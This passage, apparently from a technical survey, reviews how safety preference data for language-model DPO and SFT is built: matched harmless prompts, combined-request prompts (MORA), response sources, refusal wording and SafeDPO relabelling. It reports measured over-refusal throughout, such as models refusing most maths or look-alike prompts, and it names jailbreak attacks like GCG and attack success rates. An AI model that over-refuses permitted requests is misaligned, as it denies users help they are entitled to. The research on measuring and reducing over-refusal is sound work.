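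### Harmless prompts matched to the harmful ones

If models learn to refuse in response to the harmless parts of harmful prompts, the obvious remedy is to train them to answer harmless prompts made of those same parts. Xue and colleagues did this with 248 harmless examples built from their triggers, and compared them with about 22,000 examples from Alpaca, a widely used collection of general instructions. The harmful training data came from the same source in both cases. The results below are for the Llama 3 model.

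| Test | Before training | With about 22,000 generic examples | With 248 matched examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Refusals of harmless prompts* | | | |
| OR-Bench-Hard (difficult look-alikes) | 16.83% | 99.85% | 59.21% |
| JailbreakBench, harmless half | 10% | 96% | 56% |
| Koala (general conversation) | 5% | 57.22% | 21.11% |
| SQL-1K (database queries) | 0.8% | 99.1% | 5.4% |
| GSM-8K (school mathematics) | 0% | 95.75% | 0.99% |
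| *Attack success rate* | | | |
| SORRY-Bench | 85.71% | 1.36% | 7.95% |
| JailbreakBench, harmful half | 80% | 0% | 3% |
| HEx-PHI | 84.55% | 0% | 2.12% |

The 248 matched examples limited refusals far better than a generic set almost 90 times as large, but a few more attacks succeeded. All five refusal rates in this experiment were still higher than before training, and the model refused more than half of OR-Bench-Hard. These results conflict with the claim by Xue and colleagues that their method reduces refusals to below the baseline.

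They define their overall score, "Avg", as the mean of the average refusal rate and the average attack success rate, but the figures printed for this experiment are the sum of the two. The matched data's 32.90 should therefore be 16.45. This doesn't change the ranking. However, the untrained Llama 3 model has an "Avg" of 89.95 here and 70.72 elsewhere in the paper, with the same eight rates, so it is better to use the individual rates.

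Xue and colleagues counted refusals by searching for phrases such as "Sorry, I cannot". An answer that opens with an apology can therefore count as a refusal, and a useless reply to a harmful prompt can count as a successful attack. They also ran the experiment only with SFT, a variant of SFT and reinforcement learning, not with DPO. Under reinforcement learning, matched examples again reduced refusals on OR-Bench-Hard, from 98.48 to 57.09 per cent, but attack success on SORRY-Bench rose from 8.22 to 25.33 per cent, which is no longer a small increase.

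The difference seems to come from similarity to the harmful prompts rather than from the size of the harmless set. There was no run with 248 generic examples to test this directly, but the rewritten triggers are a fairly good substitute. The second and third rewrites come from the same triggers as the clean versions, yet training on them instead raised refusals on Koala from 21.1 to 54.6 and 60.3 per cent, about the level reached with Alpaca. Attack success on SORRY-Bench fell from 8.0 to 3.5 and 4.2 per cent.

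The size of the effect is less certain. Lu and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3-8B on 20,000 Alpaca examples and 1,000 refusals, and it refused about 41 per cent of their OR-Bench prompts, also counted by keyword. That is high, but far below 99.85 per cent. The two studies differ in their starting models, their harmful data and how they weight the two kinds of example. A model that refuses 96 per cent of school mathematics problems after training on 22,000 ordinary instructions was probably pushed unusually strongly towards refusal.

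López-Ávila and colleagues tested matching on a larger scale, but only on the topic of political persuasion. They used a language model to write a harmful paraphrase of each harmful prompt and a harmless counterpart on the same subject. Adding about 5,000 harmless counterparts to the training data cut refusals of held-out harmless prompts from 32.94 to 4.16 per cent. Refusals of held-out harmful prompts fell less, from 91.88 to 87.72 per cent. The training was also SFT, with a KL penalty on the harmless examples.

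Different kinds of harmless prompts fixed different problems. General prompts reduced over-refusal broadly, matched counterparts helped mainly near the border between harmful and harmless political requests, and look-alikes reduced refusals caused by dangerous-sounding words. Combining general prompts with look-alikes lowered over-refusal more than look-alikes alone did, but also raised the rate of unsafe responses.

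For preference training, a harmful prompt and its harmless counterpart can each supply one preference pair. The model can't get both pairs right by reacting only to a detail the prompts share, such as a filing cabinet. Extending this matching to DPO is an extrapolation, but it follows from how the loss works.

Developers can also lose prompts without noticing if they discard those for which generation fails. When López-Ávila and colleagues made one attempt to generate a refusal for each harmful prompt, 8,009 attempts failed a check by a judge model. Discarding those prompts would have removed 19.88 per cent of the set, quite possibly including the prompts the model most needed to train on. After repeated attempts with stronger instructions, only 79 prompts still had no refusal.

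### Separating the prompts before safety training

Lu and colleagues change how the model represents prompts instead of adding more answers. Their method, contrastive refinement, is a short training stage before SFT that uses 250 look-alikes from XSTest and 500 harmful prompts, without any responses. The loss acts on the model's representations at a middle layer. It draws prompts of the same kind together and pushes the two kinds apart, most strongly for the prompts that are hardest to separate. The later layers stay frozen. This training lowers $K$ between look-alikes and harmful prompts, so the refusals learned afterwards spread less to the look-alikes.

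With this stage, the share of OR-Bench prompts that Llama-3-8B answered rose from 59 to 85 per cent, while its rate of safe responses to harmful prompts fell only from 93 to 91 per cent. The model also lost some knowledge, with accuracy on one science test falling from 56 to 51 per cent. Simply adding the XSTest look-alikes to the SFT data left the share of OR-Bench prompts answered at 59 per cent for Llama-3-8B but raised it from 34 to 53 per cent for Qwen2.5-7B.

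The Llama result is compatible with the strong results Xue and colleagues got from 248 harmless examples, because the two experiments used different data. The 248 examples came from the harmful training prompts themselves and made up the entire harmless set, while the XSTest prompts had no connection to the harmful training data and were a small addition to 20,000 other instructions. A few hundred harmless prompts that look harmful, taken from a public benchmark, are a poor substitute for matched prompts, and a developer who trains on them can no longer use that benchmark as an independent test.

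### Topics, disguises and the amount of data

Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues, at the Barcelona Supercomputing Center, used DPO and a dataset called Egida to investigate how many harmful topics a dataset needs. They collected 2,949 harmful requests from nine public sources and labelled them by hand with 27 detailed topics. They then combined the requests with 20 styles of attack, 18 from earlier research and two they implemented themselves, for a total of 61,830 prompts including the originals.

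They divided the data so that no broad topic or attack style appeared in both training and testing. The training prompts covered subjects such as violent crime, cybercrime and harassment, while the test prompts covered weapons and drugs, non-violent crime and health. For each of four models, they kept only the training prompts that the model had answered unsafely. This is sensible, because a model would learn little from a pair about a request it already refuses.

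DPO reduced attack success by 10 to 30 per cent on the unseen topics and attack styles. Most of the gain came from the first 2,000 pairs, except in Qwen-2.5-7B, which kept improving steadily. Adding variety to the training data, which covered one to six broad topics and one to twelve attack styles, sometimes helped, but not by much. The number of pairs mattered more than variety, and the model family mattered more than either. After 1,000 pairs, Llama-3.1-8B was safer than Qwen-2.5-72B, a model nine times its size.

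This fits the mechanism above, in which harmful prompts resemble each other in the model's internal workings, so refusal spreads from one harmful topic to the next. In an extreme case, López-Ávila and colleagues trained a model on harmful political prompts alone, which cut its unsafe responses on three general benchmarks from 26.26 to 0.14 per cent. The same model refused 74 per cent of XSTest. The spread of refusal lets a developer train on only a few harmful topics, but it is hard to stop it from also causing over-refusal.

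Over-refusal appeared in Egida as well. Llama-3.1-70B began to refuse many more harmless prompts after about 2,000 pairs, and it refused over 20 per cent of them at close to 4,000. Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues also tested much larger training sets by adding prompts from other datasets. With 50,000 pairs, Llama-3.1-8B refused up to 35 per cent of the main OR-Bench set and 70 per cent of the hard one, while Qwen-2.5-72B stayed stable even at 100,000. Adding harmful prompts therefore doesn't always improve the result, and developers have to find the safe amount separately for each model.

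Their advice to leave out harmless prompts is harder to accept. They found that mixing Egida with general preference data, in any of the proportions they tried, left the model more open to attack than Egida alone. But they measured only attack success, not over-refusal, and they used generic data, which did little to prevent over-refusal in the experiments by Xue and colleagues. Their result therefore doesn't show that a developer can do without harmless prompts, and the over-refusal in the two Llama models suggests that such prompts are needed.

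### Prompts with a harmful and a harmless request

Huang and colleagues argue that the conflict between safety and helpfulness comes from the prompts. Most safety prompts contain a single harmful request, so the best safe response can't be very helpful. If they are right, generating more responses to the same prompts won't resolve the conflict.

They tested this by sampling 16, 32 or 64 responses to each prompt and building DPO pairs from the best safe response and the worst unsafe one. When they trained on safety and helpfulness data together, the harmless ratio was above 99 per cent every time, and the helpfulness win rates were 54.4, 53.0 and 54.3 per cent with 16, 32 and 64 samples. When they trained on the two kinds of data one after the other, the win rates were 39.6, 34.4 and 46.4 per cent. The win rate with 64 samples is nearly 7 points higher than with 16, so the ceiling isn't completely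 fixed, but it is still below the starting model's 50 per cent.

Part of the ceiling comes from how they measured helpfulness. They instructed the judge model that scored the sampled responses to ignore whether the content was illegal or dangerous. On a purely harmful prompt, helpfulness is then almost the same as compliance, so a refusal has to score badly no matter how many responses the model generates. More than 30 per cent of responses to the safety prompts received the lowest score, 1 out of 5.

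Their method, MORA (Multi-Objective Reward Assimilation), rewrites the prompts to create room for a better response:

1. Sample responses to the safety prompts, and keep the prompts whose average helpfulness is below 3.5 out of 5.
2. Join each one to a randomly chosen harmless request, and have a language model write four natural versions of the combined prompt.
3. Have the model in training write eight responses to each version. One judge model labels them safe or unsafe, and a reward model scores them.
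4. Discard any version whose eight responses are all safe or all unsafe. From the rest, choose the version with the largest gap between its highest-scoring safe response and its lowest-scoring unsafe response.
5. Use those two responses as the preferred and rejected responses for DPO.

In one example, the user asks for help getting a legally parked car towed and also asks about cognitive behavioural therapy. A good response declines the first request and answers the second. A blanket refusal is safe but scores poorly, so it is unlikely to become the preferred response. This removes the shortcut of simply refusing, which works in ordinary safety pairs.

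Huang and colleagues made 5,856 such prompts and used them in place of the ordinary safety data. The table shows the results when they trained Llama 3 on safety and helpfulness together, using UltraFeedback for the helpfulness data.

| Training | Harmless ratio | Helpfulness win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 46.73% | 50.00% |
| DPO on mixed data | 56.15% | 71.05% |
| DPO on pairs with the largest reward gap | 94.03% | 70.06% |
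| Online DPO with adjustable goals | 95.00% | 69.06% |
| MORA | 96.54% | 79.13% |

The fairest comparison for MORA is with the second DPO row, which also selects pairs from many sampled responses. MORA scored 2.5 points higher in harmlessness and 9 points higher in helpfulness. Its 79 per cent for helpfulness isn't comparable with the 54 per cent from the sampling experiment, which used a different helpfulness dataset, HelpSteer2. The average printed for MORA is 86.67, but its two rates average 87.84.

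Training order also matters. With safety first and helpfulness second, MORA reached a harmless ratio of 99.3 per cent and a win rate of 73.2 per cent. Reversing the order left it just as safe but lowered its win rate to 64.4 per cent. Ordinary DPO, also trained on safety first, had almost the same win rate as MORA in that order, 72.3 per cent, but a harmless ratio of only 56.5 per cent. In another experiment, Huang and colleagues kept 10,000 ordinary safety examples and added up to 5,000 combined prompts. Once they had added some, the harmless ratio stayed above 97 per cent and the win rate rose to as much as 73 per cent.

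MORA leaves the conflict between safety and helpfulness in place for any single harmful request. Refusing to help with the car is still unhelpful to the person who wants it towed. The combined prompt allows a response that is both safe and helpful only because it contains a second, harmless request. If Huang and colleagues had tested their models only on combined prompts, the gains would have been almost meaningless.

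But they tested harmlessness on AdvBench, a set of harmful requests, and helpfulness on AlpacaEval, a set of ordinary ones. Neither benchmark combines the two, so the improvement carries over to prompts unlike those MORA creates. The most likely explanation is that the conflict in ordinary DPO was partly an artefact of training. The model had learned from safety pairs to refuse too broadly, and it learned from the combined prompts to refuse one request while still helping with another.

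They didn't test look-alikes, which would be the hardest test of that explanation. In a combined prompt, the harmful and harmless requests are separate and usually about unrelated subjects, so a model can succeed by spotting the half that sounds dangerous. That skill doesn't help with the Python process example, where the harmless request itself sounds dangerous. A developer who uses MORA should therefore include matched harmless prompts and measure refusals on them separately.

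## Producing the preferred and the rejected response

Each prompt needs two responses. A developer can sample both from the model in training and rank them, or take the preferred one from people or a stronger model. Older methods had the model revise its own bad answer, or told it to write one good answer and one bad one. The choice matters because DPO trains the model on any difference between the two responses, and responses from different sources differ in much more than safety.

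### From revising answers to sampling and ranking them

In *Constitutional AI*, a helpful-only assistant corrected its own answers. In one example, a user wants help hacking into a neighbour's wifi, and the assistant recommends an app. The assistant then gets a fixed instruction to point out what is harmful in its reply, and it writes that hacking invades the neighbour's privacy and may be illegal. After a second instruction to rewrite the reply, it advises against the hacking. The loop can run several times, each time with a principle drawn at random from a short list. Revisions were less harmful when the assistant wrote a critique first than when it rewrote the reply straight away.

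Anthropic used the revisions as SFT examples rather than pairing each one with the first reply. For the preference pairs, the fine-tuned model wrote two new responses to each harmful prompt, and a language model picked the better one in a multiple-choice question based on a principle. The language model judged only harmlessness, and people still supplied the comparisons for helpfulness. Crowdworkers preferred the resulting assistant to earlier ones trained on human labels for harm.

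RLCD (reinforcement learning from contrastive distillation), introduced in 2023, removed the judging step. The model answers each prompt twice, once with an added instruction to behave well and once with an instruction to behave badly, and the first answer is automatically labeled as preferred. This is an easy way to get a clear contrast, but the label depends on the instruction rather than on the response, so it can be wrong whenever the model ignores the instruction.

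Developers still use parts of both methods. To build safety pairs for Bilibili's Index model, Li and colleagues used the fine-tuned model's ordinary answer as the rejected response and compared two sources for the preferred one. They tried refusals written by people and refusals generated by the model itself with a system prompt (a standing instruction placed before the conversation) to refuse. The human refusals were very improbable under the model, and training on them inflated the refusal rate and made the model forget other skills. The model's own refusals had neither side effect, so Li and colleagues adopted them, though they give no figures for the comparison.

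The more common approach is to sample several responses and have a judge model rank them. *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026), on a family of Japanese models, describes a typical version. The fine-tuned model writes four responses to each safety prompt, and a larger open model, gpt-oss-120b, scores them for safety from 1 to 5. The highest-scoring response becomes the preferred one and the lowest-scoring the rejected one. The developers keep a pair only if the preferred response scores above 3, the two scores differ by at least 1, and the longer response has at most 1.5 times as many tokens as the shorter.

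Because the model makes only four attempts at each prompt, the first filter tends to remove the prompts that the model rarely answers safely, which are the ones most needed for training. The filters also keep pairs scored 5 and 4, in which both responses may be refusals. In experiments by Razin and colleagues, training on data made up mostly of such pairs lowered refusal rates.

### Seven ways of building pairs

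Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) make the most direct comparison of response sources in *More is Less*. They used six models with 7 or 8 billion parameters from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families. They fine-tuned each model on 50,000 general examples and 50,000 from PKU-SafeRLHF, then trained it with DPO on response pairs for 10,000 PKU-SafeRLHF prompts, changing only the responses between runs. To test safety, they gave each model 100 harmful requests from AdvBench and had GPT-4o grade the responses from 1 to 5. They counted an attack as successful only if the response scored 5.

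The table gives the attack success rates in per cent, with a simple average over the six models in the last column.

| Preferred response | Rejected response | Llama 2 | Llama 3.1 | Mistral 0.1 | Mistral 0.3 | Qwen 2 | Qwen 2.5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The dataset's preferred response | The model's own | 51 | 64 | 31 | 56 | 69 | 68 | 56.5 |
| A larger model's | The model's own | 47 | 50 | 33 | 62 | 69 | 68 | 54.8 |
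| GPT-4o's | The model's own | 53 | 56 | 30 | 52 | 66 | 66 | 53.8 |
| Best from the six models | Worst from the six models | 39 | 26 | 3 | 17 | 45 | 40 | 28.3 |
| The dataset's preferred response | The dataset's rejected response | 22 | 27 | 4 | 25 | 35 | 41 | 25.7 |
| Best from eleven models | Worst from eleven models | 25 | 30 | 4 | 5 | 30 | 39 | 22.2 |
| The model's own best | The model's own worst | 10 | 16 | 1 | 3 | 27 | 29 | 14.3 |

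A reward model ranked the responses in the three rows that list a best and a worst response. The pool of eleven models consists of the original six, GPT-4o, and four larger open models.

Pairs made entirely from the model's own responses gave the safest result for all six models. Pairing GPT-4o's answers with the model's own was among the worst methods, and attacks succeeded 30 to 66 per cent of the time. With only 100 prompts, the gap between 27 and 30 per cent for Qwen 2 could easily be chance, but the gap between 16 and 56 per cent for Llama 3.1 is unlikely to be. Wang and colleagues reached the same conclusion with 10,000 prompts from Anthropic's harmlessness data.

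In separate training runs with UltraFeedback prompts, each model's average over five benchmarks of general ability varied by at most 2 points between methods, but some individual scores varied more. Mistral 0.3 scored 37 per cent on MMLU, a test of knowledge, when it trained with GPT-4o's answers as the preferred responses and its own as the rejected ones, compared with 47 per cent after training on the original pairs. Its score on TruthfulQA, which tests for common misconceptions, was 50 per cent instead of 39, so its average hardly changed.

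The attack success rates measure willingness to go along with a request more than the practical harm in the answer. For example, when a prompt asked for a script that exploits software vulnerabilities, two of the Llama 2 models only described what such a script should do, without writing any code, and GPT-4o gave both the worst grade. Wang and colleagues also did not measure over-refusal, so the models trained on their own responses may have become safer partly by refusing too much.

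### Is it a shortcut?

Wang and colleagues think that mixed pairs, whose two responses come from different models, teach the model to tell two writers apart rather than to recognize what makes a response safe. Their first piece of evidence is the training loss, which dropped almost to zero within a few steps when GPT-4o's answers were paired with the model's own. When the model generated both responses, the loss started high and fell slowly.

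A quick drop in the loss is a problem because DPO weights each pair by $1 - e^{-\text{loss}}$. A pair with a loss of 0.01 gets a weight of about 0.01, a fiftieth of its starting weight. If the model can reach that point just by sounding more like GPT-4o, it will learn very little more about safety from that pair.

The second piece of evidence comes from a linear classifier, a simple model used to tell preferred responses from rejected ones. On the pairs with GPT-4o's answers, its scores clustered near 1 for the preferred responses and near 0 for the rejected ones, with almost no overlap, while on the self-generated pairs the scores overlapped much more. Across all models and datasets, attack success was lowest when the preferred and rejected responses were moderately easy to separate. Pairs that are very hard to separate may have weak or contradictory labels.

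Wang and colleagues also tried to find the cue behind the shortcut, using pairs that each contained a human-chosen response and one of the model's own. Attack success started at 51 per cent. Matching the average length of the two sides brought it to 49 per cent, keeping only pairs with equal relevance to the prompt brought it to 53, and removing stray formatting, such as speaker labels and list symbols, raised it to 60. None of these features alone explains the problem, though a model could still use several of them together. Matching average lengths leaves large differences within individual pairs, which the length filter in *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* would catch.

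A simpler explanation for much of the gap is that the three worst methods assumed the model's own response was worse, without comparing the two responses. In the other four, people or a reward model compared them. The fine-tuned models had already trained on 50,000 safety examples, so they probably declined at least some of the harmful prompts. The three worst methods mark those refusals as rejected, even when they are good.

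Two rows of the table use the same preferred responses, the ones people chose for the original dataset. Replacing the dataset's rejected response with the model's own raised average attack success from 25.7 to 56.5 per cent, so unfamiliar text on the preferred side can't be the whole problem. Attack success rose either because the preferred and rejected responses came from different writers, or because the model's own responses were often safer than the preferred ones. The second explanation is quite likely, because many of the dataset's preferred responses are unsafe. Pairing one of them with a refusal as the rejected response trains the model to prefer the unsafe answer.

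Wang and colleagues describe versions of the GPT-4o and larger-model pairs in which a reward model decides which response is better. Results for these versions would distinguish between the two explanations, but the full results table doesn't include them. It also doesn't include results for the models before DPO, so it doesn't show whether GPT-4o's answers made the models less safe or just failed to make them safer.

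The source of the text probably matters somewhat. Among the three methods that used a reward model, using the model's own responses gave an average attack success rate 8 points lower than using the pool of eleven and 14 points lower than using the pool of six. But wrong labels may explain most of the much larger gap between these three methods and the three worst ones.

### Using a stronger model's text earlier

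In *POROver* (2024; ICML 2025), Karaman, Zabir and colleagues got much better results with GPT-4o. They used its responses first for SFT and then for preference pairs. They measured usefulness as the share of look-alike prompts that the trained model answers, which is 100 per cent minus the over-refusal rate.

They first generated eight GPT-4o responses to each of 20,000 ordinary instructions and kept one per instruction. The table shows both rates on OR-Bench for Llama-3.1-8B at each stage.

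| Training | Safe responses to harmful prompts | Look-alikes answered |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary instructions, answered by GPT-3 | 59.9% | 98.3% |
| Ordinary instructions, answered by GPT-4o | 91.6% | 92.0% |
| The same, plus 2,000 safe GPT-3.5 responses to harmful prompts | Similar to the next row | 11.1% |
| The same, plus 20,000 safe GPT-4o responses instead | 98.6% | 57.6% |
| DPO after the previous row | 97.9% | 82.1% |

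The figures of 11.1 and 57.6 per cent come from two separate models, not from one model before and after further training. Both models answered fewer look-alikes than they would have without any safety examples. Their training sets also differ in size as well as in which model wrote the responses, with the GPT-4o set ten times as large. With only 2,000 GPT-4o responses, the model was less safe than with 2,000 from GPT-3.5. Karaman and colleagues suggest that the style of the responses explains this difference. Short refusals are easy to learn and seem easy to overuse. GPT-3.5's responses averaged 60 words, while GPT-4o's averaged 172 or 197 depending on how they were selected.

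For the DPO stage, Karaman and colleagues built separate pairs for look-alikes and harmful prompts:

1. They gave the fine-tuned model look-alikes from OR-Bench's large collection, after removing the test prompts, and kept those it refused. The refusal became the rejected response.
2. GPT-4o wrote eight responses to each of these prompts. A judge model removed any refusals, and a reward model picked the most helpful of the rest as the preferred response.
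3. For harmful prompts, both responses came from GPT-4o. A safety classifier scored eight responses from 0 to 1, and the safest became the preferred response and the least safe the rejected one.
4. They kept a harmful prompt only if its lowest score was below a threshold and its highest was above 1 minus that threshold.

Setting the threshold to zero, which removes all the harmful pairs, significantly reduced safety and hardly improved usefulness. With a threshold of 0.5, which admits pairs with little contrast, the model stayed safe but continued to refuse too much. Thresholds of 0.01, 0.03 and 0.1 gave similar results.

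The same procedure raised the share of OR-Bench look-alikes that Phi-3-7B answered from 54.8 to 85.0 per cent, while its safety fell by less than a point. On XSTest, Llama-3.1-8B improved much less, from 89.2 to 90.8 per cent. Karaman and colleagues say this is because there was little room for improvement. They may be right, but the training prompts also came from the same collection as the OR-Bench test, so part of the larger gain may not carry over to other kinds of look-alikes.

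### Do the two results conflict?

The preferred and rejected responses don't need to come from the same writer for the SFT stage. SFT raises the probability of one response without comparing it with another, so the model has no difference between writers to exploit.

The DPO stage is harder to reconcile with the results of Wang and colleagues, because the look-alike pairs contrast GPT-4o's answer with the model's own, as did one of the worst methods they tested. But here a judge model had confirmed that the rejected response was a refusal and the preferred one was not, which made the labels much more reliable. The harmful pairs also had GPT-4o's text on both sides, so those responses couldn't be told apart by whether they sounded like GPT-4o. Finally, the model had already trained on about 40,000 GPT-4o responses, which must have made its own writing more similar to GPT-4o's.

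*Patching LLM Like Software* (2025) also combines the two stages. It trains a small add-on to a model, first with SFT on answers from an improved model and then with DPO, using those answers as the preferred responses and the original model's as the rejected ones. SFT alone improved safety only a little, and DPO alone improved it but damaged text quality. Using both produced fluent, safe text. Xu and colleagues likewise got safer results from DPO after extra fine-tuning on safe responses.

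Both comparisons suggest that fine-tuning first helps, but neither shows how much of the harm in *More is Less* came from unfamiliar text and how much from wrong labels. To separate the two, one could take a model already fine-tuned on GPT-4o's text and train it on the GPT-4o pairs from *More is Less*, once with the original labels and once with labels checked by a reward model. For now, a developer with access to a stronger model should probably use its responses for SFT first. If those responses also go into preference pairs, a judge should check both sides of each pair, and some pairs should have the stronger model's text on both sides.

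### What the safe response should say

The wording of a refusal can teach a model to over-refuse, even when the refusal is correctly labelled. Kim and Kim split the refusals in a safety dataset into two parts, a stock statement such as "Sorry, but I can't help with that request" and the reason for refusing. They then fine-tuned four base models on 1,024 ordinary examples and 256 safety examples, changing only how the safety responses were put together. The table shows the share of prompts that Llama-3.1-8B answered. The harmful prompts come from AdvBench and MaliciousInstruct, and the harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones come from XSTest and OKTest.

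| Safety responses in training | Harmful prompts answered | Look-alikes answered |
|---|---|---|
| Stock refusal, then reason | 2% and 2% | 39% and 41% |
| Stock refusal only | 3% and 2% | 48% and 44% |
| "Thank you for asking!", then reason | 2% and 4% | 44% and 46% |
| Refusal in 15 different wordings, then reason | 2% and 2% | 55% and 55% |
| Reason, then stock refusal | 2% and 4% | 60% and 54% |
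| Reason only | 2% and 6% | 71% and 60% |
| Reason that names the requested act | 4% and 5% | 80% and 72% |

Dropping the stock refusal but keeping the reason led the model to answer 71 per cent of XSTest look-alikes, up from 39 per cent. Reasons that mentioned the requested act, such as counterfeiting money, worked better than ones that referred only to "this kind of behavior".

The row with the polite greeting is the most informative, because the greeting doesn't mention refusal but did almost as much damage as the stock refusal. When the safety examples share a fixed opening, the model seems to connect alarming words with that opening and then continue with reasons to decline. This fits Lu and colleagues' emphasis on the first token of a response. Varying the wording of the refusal helped, but less than removing the refusal.

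Kim and Kim also tested the connection with particular words. They took the reason-only data and added a stock refusal only where the prompt contained a chosen word, which affected about 51 of the 256 safety examples. When the word was "shoot", the share of harmless "shoot" prompts that the model answered fell from 88 to 72 per cent, while it stayed at 88 or 90 per cent in the versions for other words. The result for "money" is less clear, because the share of harmless "money" prompts answered fell from 60 to 36 per cent in the version for that word, but also to 42 per cent in every other version.

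Length doesn't explain the advantage of giving only reasons. When Kim and Kim cut each reason to one sentence, about as long as a stock refusal, a model trained on these short reasons still answered many more look-alikes than one trained on stock refusals. The ranking of the main methods held for models of around 70 billion parameters and for safety sets of up to 2,048 examples.

Training on reasons alone reduced safety only slightly. Llama-3.1-8B answered 6 per cent of the MaliciousInstruct prompts after this training, compared with 2 per cent after training on the full refusal, though the 6 per cent figure fell to 2 per cent when a second model judged the responses. On four benchmarks that include disguised prompts, the average rates of harmful compliance were 20 and 21 per cent respectively.

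All of these experiments used SFT, but the same approach should help with the preferred responses in DPO, where a stock apology can also become a shortcut. A developer could produce these preferred responses with the system-prompt method used by Li and colleagues, telling the model to explain the problem with the request and leave out the apology. The rejected response should still be a harmful answer, not a stock refusal.

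Refusals without stock phrases also make safety tests that search for those phrases unreliable. For the Llama 2 model that Wang and colleagues trained on its own responses, such a search gave an attack success rate of 66 per cent, while grading by GPT-4o gave 10 per cent. And a reply that only lists the dangers of blowing up a house may leave a user unsure whether the model has declined.

A refusal can also point the user to other help. *PsychoSafe* (2026) grades refusals on psychological grounding, relevance and whether they mention outside resources. Its method improved the overall quality of refusals by 28 per cent, but one version of its prompt lowered a commonsense reasoning score by 5 points.

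### Judging the request before answering

The reason for a refusal can also come before the model decides how to respond. In *ERPO*, Feng, Ding and colleagues (2025) train a chat model to write a short judgment of the request's safety before its reply. They call this ex-ante reasoning, and later renamed the method SAFER. It targets requests whose danger isn't obvious from the wording, such as one that gives a nerve agent's structure in chemical notation instead of its name.

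Feng and colleagues condensed the usage policies of Meta, Google, Anthropic and OpenAI into rules for 14 types of risk. GPT-4o assigned each harmful prompt to a type, then wrote a judgment based on the prompt, a safe response and the rules for that type. Giving it all the rules at once had led to inaccurate references. To get bad judgments for the rejected side, they told DeepSeek-V3 that the unsafe response was the preferred one and asked it to argue that the request was safe. DeepSeek-V3 also graded the judgments, and the best-rated ones went into the data.

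After SFT on the good judgments, including some that followed the opening of an unsafe answer, they trained the model with DPO on ranked responses. For harmful prompts, the ranking was:

1. A correct judgment and a safe response.
2. The start of a wrong judgment, followed by a correction and a safe response.
3. A wrong judgment and an unsafe response.

For harmless prompts, a good answer that followed a brief judgment ranked above the same answer after a long one, and both ranked above a poor answer. This teaches the model to keep its judgment brief when a request doesn't need a long one.

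The table shows the results for Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The first three numeric columns are attack success rates. GCG is an attack that adds an automatically optimised string to the prompt, and SciKnowEval tests the model on requests to misuse chemistry and biology.

| Training | HarmBench | HarmBench with GCG | SciKnowEval | Appropriate replies on XSTest | School mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
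| None beyond the released model | 25.0% | 30.0% | 37.2% | 88.5% | 81.5% |
| Ordinary DPO | 26.3% | 49.4% | 13.5% | 90.0% | 81.4% |
| SFT with judgments | 7.5% | 5.0% | 10.3% | 92.5% | 76.3% |
| SFT with judgments, then DPO | 7.5% | 6.3% | 1.9% | 97.0% | 81.6% |

SFT accounts for all of the gain on HarmBench. DPO then reduced over-refusal and successful attacks on scientific topics, and restored the mathematics score that SFT had lowered. In the base version of Llama 3, however, DPO also cut HarmBench attack success from 11.3 per cent to zero. The comparison with ordinary DPO doesn't show how much the written judgment contributes, because ordinary DPO didn't use GPT-4o's reasoning about the rules.

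DPO also worked on these pairs, even though different models wrote the text. GPT-4o wrote the good judgments and DeepSeek-V3 the bad ones, so the model could have learned to recognize the writer instead of the quality of the judgment. But it had already trained on GPT-4o's judgments, and the middle response in the ranking for harmful prompts starts with DeepSeek-V3's text and continues with GPT-4o's correction. The opening therefore does less to distinguish this response from the worst one, and the model has to learn from the correction.

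The main drawback is delay, since the model has to write its judgment before it answers. Feng and colleagues ran three more rounds of DPO, rejecting judgments longer than a reference summary. On 500 harmless requests, this cut the average judgment to a quarter of its length after SFT. The model also scored slightly better on general knowledge, but it was still slower than one that answers directly.

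## Labelling pairs when safety and helpfulness disagree

A person or a judge model has to choose the preferred response to each prompt. This is easy when one response is both safer and more helpful. When the safer response is less helpful, the label depends on how the developer ranks the two goals, and a different ranking can reverse it.

Suppose a judge model scores three responses to a harmful prompt from 1 to 10 on each goal.

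| Response | Safety | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| A, a bare refusal | 9 | 3 |
| B, a full answer | 4 | 9 |
| C, a refusal with an explanation and a safe alternative | 9 | 7 |

Three simple rules rank them differently.

| Rule | Ranking | Preferred response in the pair A–B |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness alone | B, C, A | B |
| Average of the two scores (8 for C, 6.5 for B, 6 for A) | C, B, A | B |
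| Safety first, with helpfulness to break ties | C, A, B | A |

C beats A under every rule because it is just as safe and more helpful. Switching from equal weights to safety first changes only the order of A and B. If safety has a weight of $w$ and helpfulness has a weight of $1-w$, C ranks above B when $w$ is above 2/7 (about 0.29), and A ranks above B when $w$ is above 6/11 (about 0.55).

The labels on pairs like A–B therefore determine how cautious the model becomes. When the only alternative to complying is an unhelpful refusal, the model learns to comply if B is marked as preferred and to refuse if A is. The choice of rule wouldn't matter if a dataset contained only pairs like A–C.

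### SafeDPO: keep, swap or drop

Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *SafeDPO*, settle these conflicts with yes-or-no safety labels. They start from pairs with a helpfulness preference and a safety label on each response, and relabel them as follows:

- If the preferred response is safe, keep the pair.
- If the preferred response is unsafe and the rejected one is safe, swap them.
- If both responses are unsafe, drop the pair.

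In the example, suppose that a safety score above 5 counts as safe. The helpfulness ranking is B, C, A. SafeDPO swaps the two pairs that contain B, which is unsafe, and keeps C above A. This gives C, A, B, the same ranking as safety first. The two rules can differ when both responses are safe or both are unsafe. If B scored 6 for safety instead of 4, SafeDPO would count it as safe and rank it first, while safety first would still rank it last.

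This relabelling is equivalent, in theory, to a hard ban on unsafe responses. Kim and colleagues take the RLHF objective and change the reward:

$$r_c(x,y) = \begin{cases} r(x,y) & \text{if } y \text{ is safe} \\ -\infty & \text{if } y \text{ is unsafe} \end{cases}$$

As in the derivation of DPO, the best model scales the reference model's probabilities by $e^{r/\beta}$. This factor is now zero for unsafe responses, so the best model never writes them. Among safe responses, more helpful ones still gain probability relative to less helpful ones.

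The Bradley-Terry model gives the labels that annotators would choose if they judged by this reward. For two safe responses, the helpfulness preference stands. For one safe and one unsafe response, the gap between the rewards is infinite, so the safe response is always preferred, however unhelpful it is. For two unsafe responses, the order doesn't matter because the best model writes neither. These are the keep, swap and drop steps, so ordinary DPO on the relabelled pairs optimizes the banned-response objective without a reward model or a cost model.

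The helpfulness vote therefore has no effect when only one response is safe. The model can learn to be more helpful only from pairs in which both responses are safe.

### What the equivalence assumes

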